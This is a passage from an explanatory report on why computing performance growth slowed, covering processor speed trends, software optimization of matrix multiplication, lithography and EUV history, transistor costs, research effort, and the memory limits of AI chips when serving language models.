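| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | just under 12% | about 6 years |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 8 years |

Performance grows 66-fold in a decade at 52 percent a year, but only 2.4-fold at 9 percent. The later rates may overstate how much single cores improved, because since 2007 the best scores have relied on compilers (the programs that translate code into machine instructions) that automatically spread some of the work over several cores.

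Power was one of several causes of the slowdown. Much of the growth in speed before 2003 came from processors that looked ahead in a program for instructions they could carry out at the same time. Hennessy and colleagues estimate that by 2003 such designs and other improvements in architecture had made processors 7.5 times as fast as better circuits alone would have. To look ahead, a processor has to guess which way each branch in the program will go, and it wastes energy when it guesses wrong. With 15 branches in progress, a processor that guesses each one correctly 99.3 percent of the time gets all of them right only 90 percent of the time. Designers were running out of instructions to overlap at about the time they reached the power limit. Hennessy and colleagues partly blame Amdahl's law for the slowdown after 2011 and the slowing of Moore's law for the slowdown after 2015.

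### Speed left in the software

While hardware doubled in speed every year or two, programmers could write code that was easy to produce but slow to run. Charles Leiserson of MIT and his colleagues measured how much speed such code can leave unused. On a server with 18 cores, they multiplied two matrices, square tables of numbers with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. The times come from Leiserson's lecture and from *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023), which lists the later steps.

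| Version | Seconds | Speedup over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 |
| Compiler optimization | 54.6 | 3.3 |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 | 18 |
| Division into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 |
| Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Vector instructions, written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 |

The first version took almost six hours. Python is slow here because an interpreter reads and decodes each statement every time the program reaches it. Java translates frequently used code into machine instructions while the program runs, and a C compiler translates all the code beforehand.

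The next large gain came from swapping two lines of code. A processor fetches data from memory in blocks of 64 bytes, enough for eight numbers, and keeps recent blocks in a small, fast memory called a cache. The original program moved down the columns of one matrix, where successive numbers were 4,096 places apart in memory, so it used only one number from each block. In the new order, it moved along the rows and used all eight. The share of memory accesses that missed the cache fell from 7.7 percent to 1 percent.

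After turning on the compiler's optimizations, the researchers used all 18 cores and got the full 18-fold speedup, which is rare because few tasks divide so evenly. They then split the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the cache. Calculating one row of the result takes about 16.8 million memory accesses, while a 64-by-64 block, which contains as many numbers, takes about 530,000. Finally, they used vector instructions, which apply the same operation to several numbers at once.

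The last version was about 53,000 times as fast as the first on the same machine and with the same amount of arithmetic. Processors that improved by 52 percent a year would take 26 years to match that gain. The extra cores and vector instructions account for a factor of about 60, so the other changes made the program about 900 times as fast. Leiserson and colleagues published a version of this comparison in Science in 2020, with a total speedup of about 63,000. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore’s Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, breaks that total into successive factors of about 50, 7, 20 and 9.

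Most programs have much less to gain. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) warns that Python is so badly suited to this task that such comparisons give exaggerated results. People who multiply large matrices in Python normally call an expertly optimized library, and Intel's was about as fast as the team's best version. That version already reached 42 percent of the server's theoretical peak, so perfect code could be at most 2.4 times faster.

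Programmers also have to repeat some of the work when the hardware changes. On a newer server with 48 cores, Schardl found that the version with compiler-chosen vector instructions reached less than 4 percent of the peak. Rewriting its innermost part by hand made it about 16 times as fast.

### New transistor designs

Engineers also changed the transistor itself. In 2003 Intel introduced strained silicon, a slightly stretched or compressed crystal through which charge moves more easily, so a transistor carries more current at the same voltage. In 2007 it replaced the thin silicon oxide under the gate with a hafnium-based "high-k" insulator, which can be several times thicker for the same capacitance and so leaks much less. Transistors with fins, mass-produced from 2011, raise the channel above the surface so that the gate covers three of its sides and can shut off the current more completely.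 In gate-all-around transistors, the gate surrounds a stack of thin silicon ribbons. Samsung began producing them in 2022, and by 2026 Intel and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC were also making them in volume. However well the gate controls an ordinary transistor, the current at room temperature falls at most tenfold for each 0.06-volt drop in gate voltage, so the operating voltage still cannot fall much.

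Transistor counts kept rising. Apple's M2 processor of 2022 had 20 billion transistors, 17 times as many as the newest Intel chip in the textbook's 2010 edition, or a doubling about every 2.9 years. Manufacturers had switched their main products to multiple cores in only about a year, and for work that can be split among cores, this made up for much of the lost clock speed. But the industry only partly overcame the power limit, because neither the speed of single cores nor the energy efficiency of general-purpose processors returned to its earlier rate of growth.

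## Printing smaller transistors

Chips kept gaining transistors after the power limit of the mid-2000s because manufacturers could still print smaller ones. They print them with light, in a process called photolithography, or lithography for short. Since 1977, experts have repeatedly predicted that light would soon be too coarse to print smaller transistors. Engineers have overcome each of those limits, but their machines have become extremely expensive, and smaller transistors may no longer be cheaper.

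### How lithography works

A manufacturer coats a silicon wafer with resist, a chemical that becomes soluble where light strikes it, and projects the image of a mask onto the coated wafer. The mask carries the pattern of one layer of the circuit, usually at four times its final size. The manufacturer washes away the exposed resist with a developer. The remaining resist protects the surface underneath while the manufacturer etches the bare parts or adds material to them. The process then repeats for the next layer. The same steps produce more transistors when the pattern is finer.

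ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, gives this formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

feature size = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The coefficient k1 depends on the rest of the process, including the mask and the resist, and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

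That minimum follows from how light passes through a fine pattern. Evenly spaced lines split light into separate beams, and the sines of neighboring beams' angles differ by the wavelength divided by the spacing. The lens has to collect at least two beams, because one alone would light the wafer evenly. The two beams can be no farther apart than opposite edges of the lens, where the sines of their angles differ by twice the numerical aperture. The smallest printable spacing is therefore the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture. Each spacing contains a line and an equal gap, so the line is half as wide, which gives the factor of one quarter.

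The table shows the formula's results for the three main kinds of light used in advanced chipmaking. Wavelengths and feature sizes are in nanometers (nm), or millionths of a millimeter.

| Light | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Feature at k1 = 0.25 | Feature at k1 = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet, through water | 193 | 1.35 | 36 | 43 |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10 | 12 |
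| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 | 0.55 | 6 | 7 |

EUV light has one-fourteenth the wavelength of deep ultraviolet, but the features it prints are only 3.5 times smaller because EUV optics collect a narrower cone of light. The names of manufacturing processes don't match any of these figures. On a "3 nm" chip, the closest lines are more than 20 nm apart.

### Predictions that light would reach its limit

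*Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) traced how confidently experts predicted the end of optical lithography. In 1977 they assumed that k1 was about 1, that wavelengths below about 240 nm were impractical and that the numerical aperture could not exceed 0.167. With those values, the formula gives a smallest printable feature of 240/0.167, or about 1,440 nm. Machines of the time used 436 nm light and could print features as small as about 2,600 nm. The experts expected X-rays or electron beams to take over because their wavelengths are much shorter.

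Depth of focus was the main limit on the aperture. An image stays sharp only over a depth of roughly 0.5 × wavelength / aperture², and manufacturers wanted that depth to be at least three times the feature size. With k1 equal to 1, this requires an aperture of at most 0.5/3, or 0.167. Manufacturers later controlled their processes well enough to work with a depth about equal to the feature size, which allowed apertures of up to 0.5. Meanwhile, Nikon and Canon made better lenses, and better resists and process control reduced k1 to about 0.8 in production and 0.5 in research.

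By 1994, experts had revised the limit of optical lithography to about 200 nm. At the industry's pace, leading-edge chips would need a replacement for it within three or four years. IBM alone had spent more than $1 billion on X-ray lithography. According to SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, that effort was based mainly on the false belief that optics could not get below 250 nm. X-ray lithography also needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, as its light source, and a membrane mask with the pattern at its final size.

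Shorter wavelengths got the industry past 200 nm, as lasers replaced lamps, first at 248 nm and then at 193 nm. Engineers also lowered k1 with phase-shift masks. Light spreads as it leaves two neighboring openings in a mask, which blurs the dark line between them. A phase-shift mask delays the light from one opening by half a wavelength, so the two waves cancel and the line stays dark. In the early 2000s, Semiconductor Digest reported that such masks should stretch 193 nm tools to the 70 nm generation of chips, "perhaps even to 65nm". Goossens, a physicist in the industry, puts k1 for the most demanding deep-ultraviolet layers at below 0.30, close to the theoretical minimum.

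The industry planned to move next to 157 nm light. In July 2002, at a workshop on 157 nm, Burn Lin of TSMC told more than 200 attendees that the plan was unrealistic, according to The Fab's *Lithography Wars*. Lin championed the simpler change of filling the gap between the lens and the wafer with water. In water, 193 nm light has a wavelength of 193/1.44, or 134 nm, which is shorter than 157 nm. Manufacturers could also keep their lasers and most of their materials. In the formula, the benefit of the water appears as a larger numerical aperture, which cannot exceed 1 in air. Water raised it from about 0.93 to 1.35 and reduced the smallest feature from 52 to 36 nm. Intel dropped 157 nm from its plans in 2003, and chipmakers were using water immersion in production by 2007.

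To go below 36 nm, manufacturers used several steps to make one layer. The formula limits only the spacing within one exposure, so a manufacturer can print every other line first and then print the rest in between, which is called double patterning. In another version, the manufacturer coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, which leaves two narrow lines in place of one. Doing this twice divides the spacing by four. But each repetition adds steps, cost and chances for misalignment. Semiconductor Digest described Moore's law as "on life support" from the time chipmakers began to need double patterning. Chinese manufacturers, who cannot buy EUV machines, still make their most advanced chips this way.

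### The long wait for extreme ultraviolet

In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the first images made with mirrors and light with a wavelength of about 11 nm, and many in his audience did not believe him. Air and glass absorb this extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Ordinary mirrors absorb it too, so engineers make EUV mirrors from dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometers thick, which together reflect about 70 percent of the light. After ten reflections, less than 3 percent is left.

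The machine therefore needs a very bright light source. ASML's *Light and lasers* describes one in which a weak laser pulse flattens each falling droplet of tin into a pancake. A stronger pulse then vaporizes the tin into a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which gives off EUV light. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second.

Weak light sources nearly stopped the project. Around 2011, prototypes for chipmakers delivered about 10 watts of EUV light, while economical production required about 250, so exposing a wafer took about 25 times too long. Tin from the plasma also dirtied the mirror that collected the light, and masks had to be almost free of defects. Each EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, so the same dose contains one-fourteenth as many photons. With fewer photons, random differences in where they land make the edges of lines rougher.

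Chipmakers paid for much of the development of EUV. In 1997 a group led by Intel committed $250 million to research at three US national laboratories after the government cut funding for the work. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23 percent of ASML for €3.85 billion and to contribute another €1.38 billion to its research. ASML then bought Cymer, which made the light sources, and raised their power to 250 watts in 2017. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years.

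In December 2002, the technology writer Hank Hogan reported that the industry expected its best machines to use 13.4 nm extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light by the end of the decade. In April 2014, EEJournal noted that opinion writers were still asking whether EUV would ever arrive. Samsung began producing chips with it in late 2018, and TSMC followed in 2019. EUV arrived about nine years later than the industry had expected in 2002 and 33 years after the first EUV images. That was about three times as long as transistors and integrated circuits took to become established.

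Manufacturers used multiple patterning to keep shrinking transistors while they waited for EUV, and they continued to use it after EUV arrived. EEJournal correctly expected them to use EUV only for the layers that needed it and cheaper machines for the rest.

### High-aperture machines

ASML's newest EUV machines, called High NA, raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. Manufacturers can use them to print, in one exposure, some patterns that would otherwise need several. But the depth over which the image is sharp shrinks from about 62 to 22 nm, by the rule for focus above. The optics also expose only half the usual area at a time, so designers of large chips have to fit their circuits into smaller fields or stitch two exposures together.

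Intel has gone furthest with the technology. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reported in July that Intel was using it for certain layers of some of its Panther Lake processors. Intel also qualified the same layers on ordinary EUV machines, and the share of working chips was the same on both. This shows the new machines work in a factory, but not that they make chips more cheaply. ASML (2026) announced that Intel had processed more than a million wafers on them by September, including wafers for tests and research.

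Other companies are moving more slowly. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, counted ten machines at four customers in September, with three more on the way. ASML (2026) reported that TSMC plans to use the machines in volume production from 2030 and that Samsung plans to use them for memory chips by 2028. ASML is also working with TSMC on larger masks that would remove the need for stitching by 2033. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix assembled a machine in 2025.

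Cost explains much of the delay. Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung keeps High-NA EUV rollout cautious as foundry profitability remains the focus* that Samsung's debate was more about financial returns than about the share of working chips. Reliability has also been an obstacle. van Gerven (2026) wrote in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* that the machines were available 84 percent of the time in July, against a target of 90 percent by the end of the year.

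Waiting to adopt new lithography technology can also be expensive. Techzine's *ASML expects first High-NA EUV-based chips within a few months* (2026) reports that more than a decade ago, Intel stayed with deep ultraviolet while TSMC bet on EUV. Intel then got stuck on an older process and lost customers to TSMC. With High NA, Intel is the early adopter and TSMC is waiting.

### What a smaller transistor costs

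Lithography machines cost a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s and two to three million in 1994, according to Henderson. Reuters' *ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* (2026) reports that a High NA machine costs roughly $400 million, twice as much as the original EUV machines. The price of the most advanced machine therefore doubled about every four and a half years from 1994 to 2026, before adjusting for inflation, though newer machines process more silicon per hour.

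The cost of whole factories has risen more slowly. A leading factory cost somewhat more than $1 billion in the mid-1990s. In 2024 TSMC put the cost of its first three Arizona factories at more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each, which implies that the cost has doubled about every seven years.

The cost per transistor is the cost of processing a wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it, so it falls when the number of transistors grows faster than the cost of the wafer. If a new generation doubles the number of transistors and raises the cost of the wafer by 40 percent, each transistor costs 1.4/2, or 0.7 times as much as before. If the cost of the wafer also doubles, the cost per transistor stays the same.

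Zvi Or-Bach, who runs the chip technology company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the saving had disappeared with the 28 nm generation, which TSMC began mass-producing around 2012. He had a commercial interest in the claim, because his company works on stacking circuits in layers as an alternative to shrinking them. But he later cited Google's Milind Shah, who said at a 2023 conference that the usual reduction to 0.7 had "stalled at 28 nm" and that costs had stayed flat since. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes Shah's figures as an increase in cost since 2012, while PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* describes them as roughly flat, with 5 nm and 3 nm chips slightly more expensive per transistor.

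Sources disagree partly because manufacturers keep their costs secret. According to Cadence, which makes chip-design software, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM said in a 2015 keynote that all the graphs of rising costs came from one model-based report by the consultancy IBS. Intel said that its own costs were still falling, but it did not publish what a wafer cost. By Intel's account, the price of a transistor fell 60,000-fold between its 4004 processor of 1971 and its 14 nm chips of the mid-2010s. That is a halving about every 2.7 years, but an average over such a long period cannot show whether the price stopped falling near the end.

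Companies may also be measuring different things. Google pays other firms to manufacture its chips, so its costs include their profit, while Intel was describing its own production. A price that stayed flat in current dollars from 2012 to 2023 fell by about a quarter after inflation. Shah's figures are newer than the model Yeric criticized and come from a large buyer, so they are good evidence that the old reduction of 30 percent per generation has ended for companies that buy their chips from others. They are weaker evidence that transistors are becoming more expensive.

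Smaller transistors can be worth buying even if they cost as much as larger ones, because they take less energy to switch, which saves money in a machine that runs all day.

### The growth of research effort

Keeping Moore's law going has also taken more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending at semiconductor companies and their equipment suppliers by the wages of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers the companies could have hired by spending the whole budget on salaries, rather than a headcount.

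Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage growth in density divided by this number. Density kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so productivity fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives this decline as about 7 percent a year. The industry doubled its research effort about every ten years to keep density growing at the same pace.

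The answer depends somewhat on which companies' spending counts. Some companies in the data mainly design chips and do little to make transistors smaller, so the blog Nintil repeated the calculation with only TSMC and the equipment makers. Their research spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about eightfold after adjusting for wages, which means that effort doubled every 6.6 years. Research productivity was therefore not constant even with the chip designers left out.

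Asterisk cites newer work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who found that American firms' patents per dollar of research have not fallen since 1977. But their study covers the whole economy, and patents do not measure how much chips improve. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy reports that Henry Kressel agrees that doubling transistor density has become harder but considers density too narrow a measure, since much research now goes into other improvements such as energy efficiency.

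The main objection is that Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages. Clancy explains that critics would count research as equally productive if the same effort kept adding the same absolute amount. By that standard, chip research has become far more productive. Transistor density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so a doubling at the end added about three million times as many transistors to a given area as a doubling at the start, and took only 18 times the effort. In its *Must-Read*, Equitable Growth asks why anyone would expect a constant number of researchers to keep producing exponential growth.

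This is a strong objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It matters less for the cost of computation, because each time buyers want to double the computation they get for the same money, they need another halving of its cost, not another equal absolute improvement.

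## Chips built for AI, and their memory limit

Shrinking transistors improves chips less than it used to, so chip designers have looked for ways to get more work out of each transistor. The most successful has been to build chips for one kind of calculation. Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which splits easily among thousands of small arithmetic units. AI developers therefore use GPUs, most of them from Nvidia, and chips designed only for neural networks, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). These chips have improved much faster than general-purpose processors. But their memory has improved more slowly than their arithmetic, and memory usually limits how fast a language model can write text.

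### More arithmetic per joule

A general-purpose processor must be able to run any program. Much of its energy and area goes into fetching, decoding and reordering instructions, according to singularitykchen's (2020) notes on a paper about specialized hardware. A chip for matrix arithmetic needs much less circuitry for these tasks because its designers know the pattern of the calculation in advance.

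Matrix instructions spread the remaining overhead over more arithmetic. Suppose handling one instruction takes 20 times as much energy as a multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a total. An instruction that does a single multiply-add then uses 21 units of energy, 20 of them overhead. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiply-adds, so a single instruction that does them all uses 84 units, or about 1.3 per multiply-add. The arithmetic becomes 16 times as efficient with the same transistors.

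The chip also moves less data. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiply-adds but involves only 32 input numbers. Each number is used in four multiply-adds, so the chip can fetch it once instead of four times. With 256-by-256 matrices, the chip can use each number 256 times per fetch.

Google's first TPU was a particularly simple chip built on these ideas. It worked with 8-bit whole numbers and passed data directly from one arithmetic unit to the next. Google designed it because speech recognition alone would otherwise have forced the company to double its data centers. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) puts the TPU's energy efficiency on neural networks at 80 times that of CPUs.

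### Shorter numbers

Computers store fractional numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest hold the fraction, which sets the precision. The number in a format's name is its total length in bits. The table shows how four formats store 0.7. FP8 has two common versions, and the table uses the more precise one.

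| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Value stored for 0.7 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.69999999 | 0.000002% |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.7002 | 0.03% |
| FP8 | 4 | 3 | 0.6875 | 1.8% |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 29% |

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Neural networks tolerate such coarse numbers well, partly because they add up thousands of products at a time and many of the rounding errors cancel.

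A number half as long takes up half the memory and half the wiring. The circuit that multiplies two such numbers shrinks even more, because it combines every digit of one with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rule of thumb that halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles how many operations a chip can do per second.

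A model's accuracy drops steeply when engineers go straight from 8-bit numbers (FP8) to 4-bit ones (FP4), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said, according to The Next Platform. They can avoid much of the loss by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. Without a scale, weights of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 would all become 0 in FP4. If the chip stores a scale of 0.01 for the group, the weights become 1, 2 and 6, which FP4 represents exactly. An Nvidia test chip that used such methods did nearly 100 trillion operations per joule, compared with about 10 trillion for the company's H100 generation.

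### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

In a 2023 keynote, Dally added up what these changes had achieved. His slides, Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compare the K20X of 2012, which did 3.94 trillion operations a second, with the H100, which does 4,000 trillion. The gain is about a thousandfold in a decade, or a doubling every year. Nvidia's supporters call the trend Huang's law, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

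Dally credited shorter number formats with a factor of about 16, more complex instructions with 12.5, and the move from 28 nm to 5 nm manufacturing with only 2.5. Together these multiply to 500. The last factor of two comes from sparsity. If developers set half of a model's weights to zero in a regular pattern, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero. Most models don't have such a pattern, and without it the H100 does 2,000 trillion operations a second, according to another set of Dally's slides.

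The Next Platform divides the total differently, attributing a factor of four to number formats and 100 to instructions and other design changes. The versions probably differ because cutting numbers from 32 bits to 8 reduces data fourfold but can shrink a multiplier circuit about sixteenfold. Both attribute a factor of 2.5 to manufacturing.

Most of these gains are hard to repeat. Developers can halve the length of the numbers once more, from eight bits to four, and many already have. A two-bit format would have only four values, and Epoch sees little or no room for anything shorter than four bits. Complex instructions can also provide little further gain. In the example above, overhead still accounts for 20 of the 84 units of energy, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by less than a third. Using more sparsity requires finding models that work well with fewer weights. Manufacturing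 can continue to improve, but a factor of 2.5 per decade on its own would double performance only every seven and a half years.

Nvidia hopes to keep finding new methods, and Dally leads a research group of more than 300 people. According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Dally thinks each new processor requires inventing and testing new techniques, whereas engineers a generation ago could rely on smaller and faster transistors.

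The thousandfold figure also compares 32-bit arithmetic on the old chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the new one. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 36 percent a year, or about 20-fold in a decade. This excludes the gains from matrix units and formats designed for AI.

### What a dollar and a joule buy

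Buyers care more about performance per dollar than per chip, because chips have become much more expensive. Using the sales, prices and specifications of 24 AI chips, Epoch AI calculates that the performance an average dollar bought grew by 49 percent a year after inflation from early 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores no higher. Buyers who also switched to shorter numbers therefore saw their operations per dollar grow by more than 49 percent a year.

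The record is short and uneven, and Epoch gives a range of 36 to 66 percent for the growth rate. Performance per dollar grew by only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch's overview gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s. The recent rate may be faster because of a lasting acceleration, or because the series ends just after a new generation of chips arrived.

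In Epoch's comparison, Google's TPU v6e offered about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch used what Google pays its manufacturing partners as the TPU's price, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large margin. Competition could reduce that margin and make computation cheaper even if the chips didn't improve.

The chips shipping in 2026 are more powerful than earlier ones, but early evidence on their price-performance is thin. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts their combined computing power at 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per TPU. Amazon says its Trainium3, which began shipping in 2026, has 30 to 40 percent better price-performance than Trainium2, as Mytton reports in *AI data center energy in 2026*. Trainium2 first appears in Epoch's sales data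 in early 2024, and two years of growth at 49 percent a year would have improved price-performance by about 120 percent. The lower figure is Amazon's own, and it may be based on real work instead of peak arithmetic.

Energy efficiency has risen more slowly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. The November 2026 overview repeats the 40 percent figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean only 29 percent a year. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), or a doubling every two and a half years. Longterm Wiki's *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, a summary of Epoch's 2023 study, gives a doubling time of three years.

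A doubling time of two to three years is close to the 2.6 years that Koomey found for general-purpose computers after 2000. AI chips do far more arithmetic per joule than those computers, but their efficiency is not clearly improving as fast as in the earlier record, when computers' efficiency doubled every 1.57 years.

Epoch also finds that computation per dollar and per watt have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of AI chips still draws about as much power as before. Total electricity use therefore grows with spending on chips.

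### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff argued in 2019 that specialization cannot replace better transistors for long. A given number of transistors allows only so many good ways to arrange a calculation, and once engineers have found them, further progress again depends on manufacturing. Fuchs and Wentzlaff called this point the accelerator wall.

To test the idea, they used the specifications of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate how much performance a chip should gain from the number, speed and energy use of its transistors. They then divided each specialized chip's actual gain by this estimate. The result, which they call the chip specialization return, measures how much better the designers used their transistors.

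Bitcoin mining repeats one fixed calculation, and switching from ordinary processors to dedicated chips brought a gain of about a thousandfold. The dedicated chips later improved 510-fold in performance per unit of area, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and better design for only 1.7. Similarly, video game frame rates rose 13- to 16-fold across several generations of GPUs, while better design contributed a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6.

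Neural networks did better, with the specialization return on reprogrammable chips rising as much as sixfold, though it did not rise further for the fastest designs. In a summary for Computer Architecture Today, Fuchs and Wentzlaff wrote that the return improved because the field was young, and they expected the improvement to fade as it matured.

Dally's small factor for manufacturing is compatible with Fuchs and Wentzlaff's result because the two calculations divide the credit differently. Fuchs and Wentzlaff credit manufacturing with everything a chip gains from having more transistors. Matrix units need many transistors, so their method would count part of Dally's factor for instructions as a gain from manufacturing. Dally's breakdown also supports their main argument, because shorter numbers and matrix instructions are gains that designers can make only once.

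Their forecasts are less reliable. For neural networks on reprogrammable chips, they projected a further two- to threefold gain in performance, assuming that transistors would stop improving at 5 nm. Manufacturers have since moved past 5 nm, and the projection was based on only four years of designs.

### Reading the weights for every token

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. To produce a token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and performs two operations per weight, multiplying it by another number and adding the result to a sum.

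Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, running on an H100. The chip can read 3.35 terabytes a second from memory and do 2,000 trillion FP8 operations a second. The times for one token are

reading: 70 × 10⁹ bytes / 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second = 20.9 milliseconds

arithmetic: 2 × 70 × 10⁹ operations / 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second = 0.07 milliseconds

Reading the weights from memory takes 300 times as long as the arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. The chip can generate at most 48 tokens a second, and doubling its arithmetic units would not raise that limit. Storing the weights in four bits instead of eight would nearly double the speed, because the chip would have half as many bytes to read. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces both the reading time and the arithmetic time.

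The memory limit applies mainly when a model generates text. When a user submits a long prompt, all of the prompt's tokens are already available, so the chip can process many of them together and read the weights once for the whole group.

### Serving many users at once

A provider can serve several users each time the chip reads the weights, which is called batching. If 32 people are waiting for their next token, the chip reads each weight once and uses it 32 times. The reading time stays the same, while the arithmetic grows with the number of users. The next table assumes that the chip reads and calculates at the same time and costs $3 an hour.

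| Users | Reading weights | Arithmetic | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 0.07 ms | 48 | 48 | $17 |
| 32 | 20.9 ms | 2.2 ms | 48 | 1,530 | $0.54 |
| 300 | 20.9 ms | 21 ms | 48 | 14,300 | $0.06 |
| 600 | 20.9 ms | 42 ms | 24 | 14,300 | $0.06 |

Up to about 300 users, each additional one is almost free. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the limit and everyone's answers slow down.

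Real systems fall well short of this, because each conversation needs its own memory. For every token so far, the chip stores intermediate results that it will need again. This stored data is called the key-value cache. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model of about this size, stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 80 layers. At one byte per number, that is 0.16 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens.

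The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights take up 70, which leaves room for the caches of only seven such conversations. Reading the weights and all seven caches takes 23.6 milliseconds, so the chip produces about 300 tokens a second in total.

Providers get around this by dividing a model among several chips. Together, eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory and need only one copy of the weights, which leaves room for about 430 conversations. If communication between the chips took no time, they would still need 23.6 milliseconds for each round of tokens, but they would produce about 18,000 tokens a second, nearly eight times as many per chip as an H100 working alone.

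Even then, the arithmetic units would be busy only about 16 percent of the time. Batching lets users share each read of the weights, but the chip must read each user's cache separately. At 8,000 tokens, reading one user's cache takes 0.39 milliseconds of a chip's time, while the arithmetic for that user's next token takes just over 0.07 milliseconds. When conversations are longer than about 1,400 tokens, memory remains the limit no matter how many users the provider adds. Long reasoning makes this worse because every token a model writes adds to the cache.

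Providers also have to choose between low cost and fast answers. InferenceMax, a benchmark for the cost of running AI models, measures both tokens per second per GPU and tokens per second per user. Tom's Hardware explains in *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* that a GPU produces the most tokens when it serves many customers at once.

### Why memory fell behind

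Memory has lagged behind arithmetic for decades. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) calculates that the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose about 60,000-fold in 20 years (doubling about every 1.3 years), while main memory bandwidth rose 100-fold (doubling about every 3 years) and bandwidth between chips rose 30-fold (doubling about every 4 years). Part of the difference comes from shorter numbers, which let hardware do more operations per second. Shorter numbers also need fewer bytes per operation, so the practical gap is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest.

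The fastest solution would be to keep the whole model on the processor chip. Reading from separate memory chips takes roughly 100 times as much energy as reading from memory on the same chip, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). But on-chip memory normally needs six transistors for each bit, and it has almost stopped shrinking. The memory cell for one bit takes up 0.021 square micrometers in both TSMC's 5 nm process and N3E, a version of its 3 nm process. At that size, the cells for a 70-gigabyte model would cover about 11,800 square millimeters, the area of nearly 15 of the largest chips, not counting wiring or arithmetic units.

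Main memory, or DRAM, stores a bit with one transistor and one capacitor, so it holds more data in the same area. Its bandwidth depends on the number of wires to the processor and the speed of each. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) adds wires by stacking DRAM chips, connecting them through holes in the silicon, and placing the stack next to the processor. The H100 has 5,120 data wires that each carry about 5.2 billion bits a second, for a total of 3.35 terabytes a second. The newest generation, HBM4, doubles the number of wires per stack from 1,024 to 2,048.

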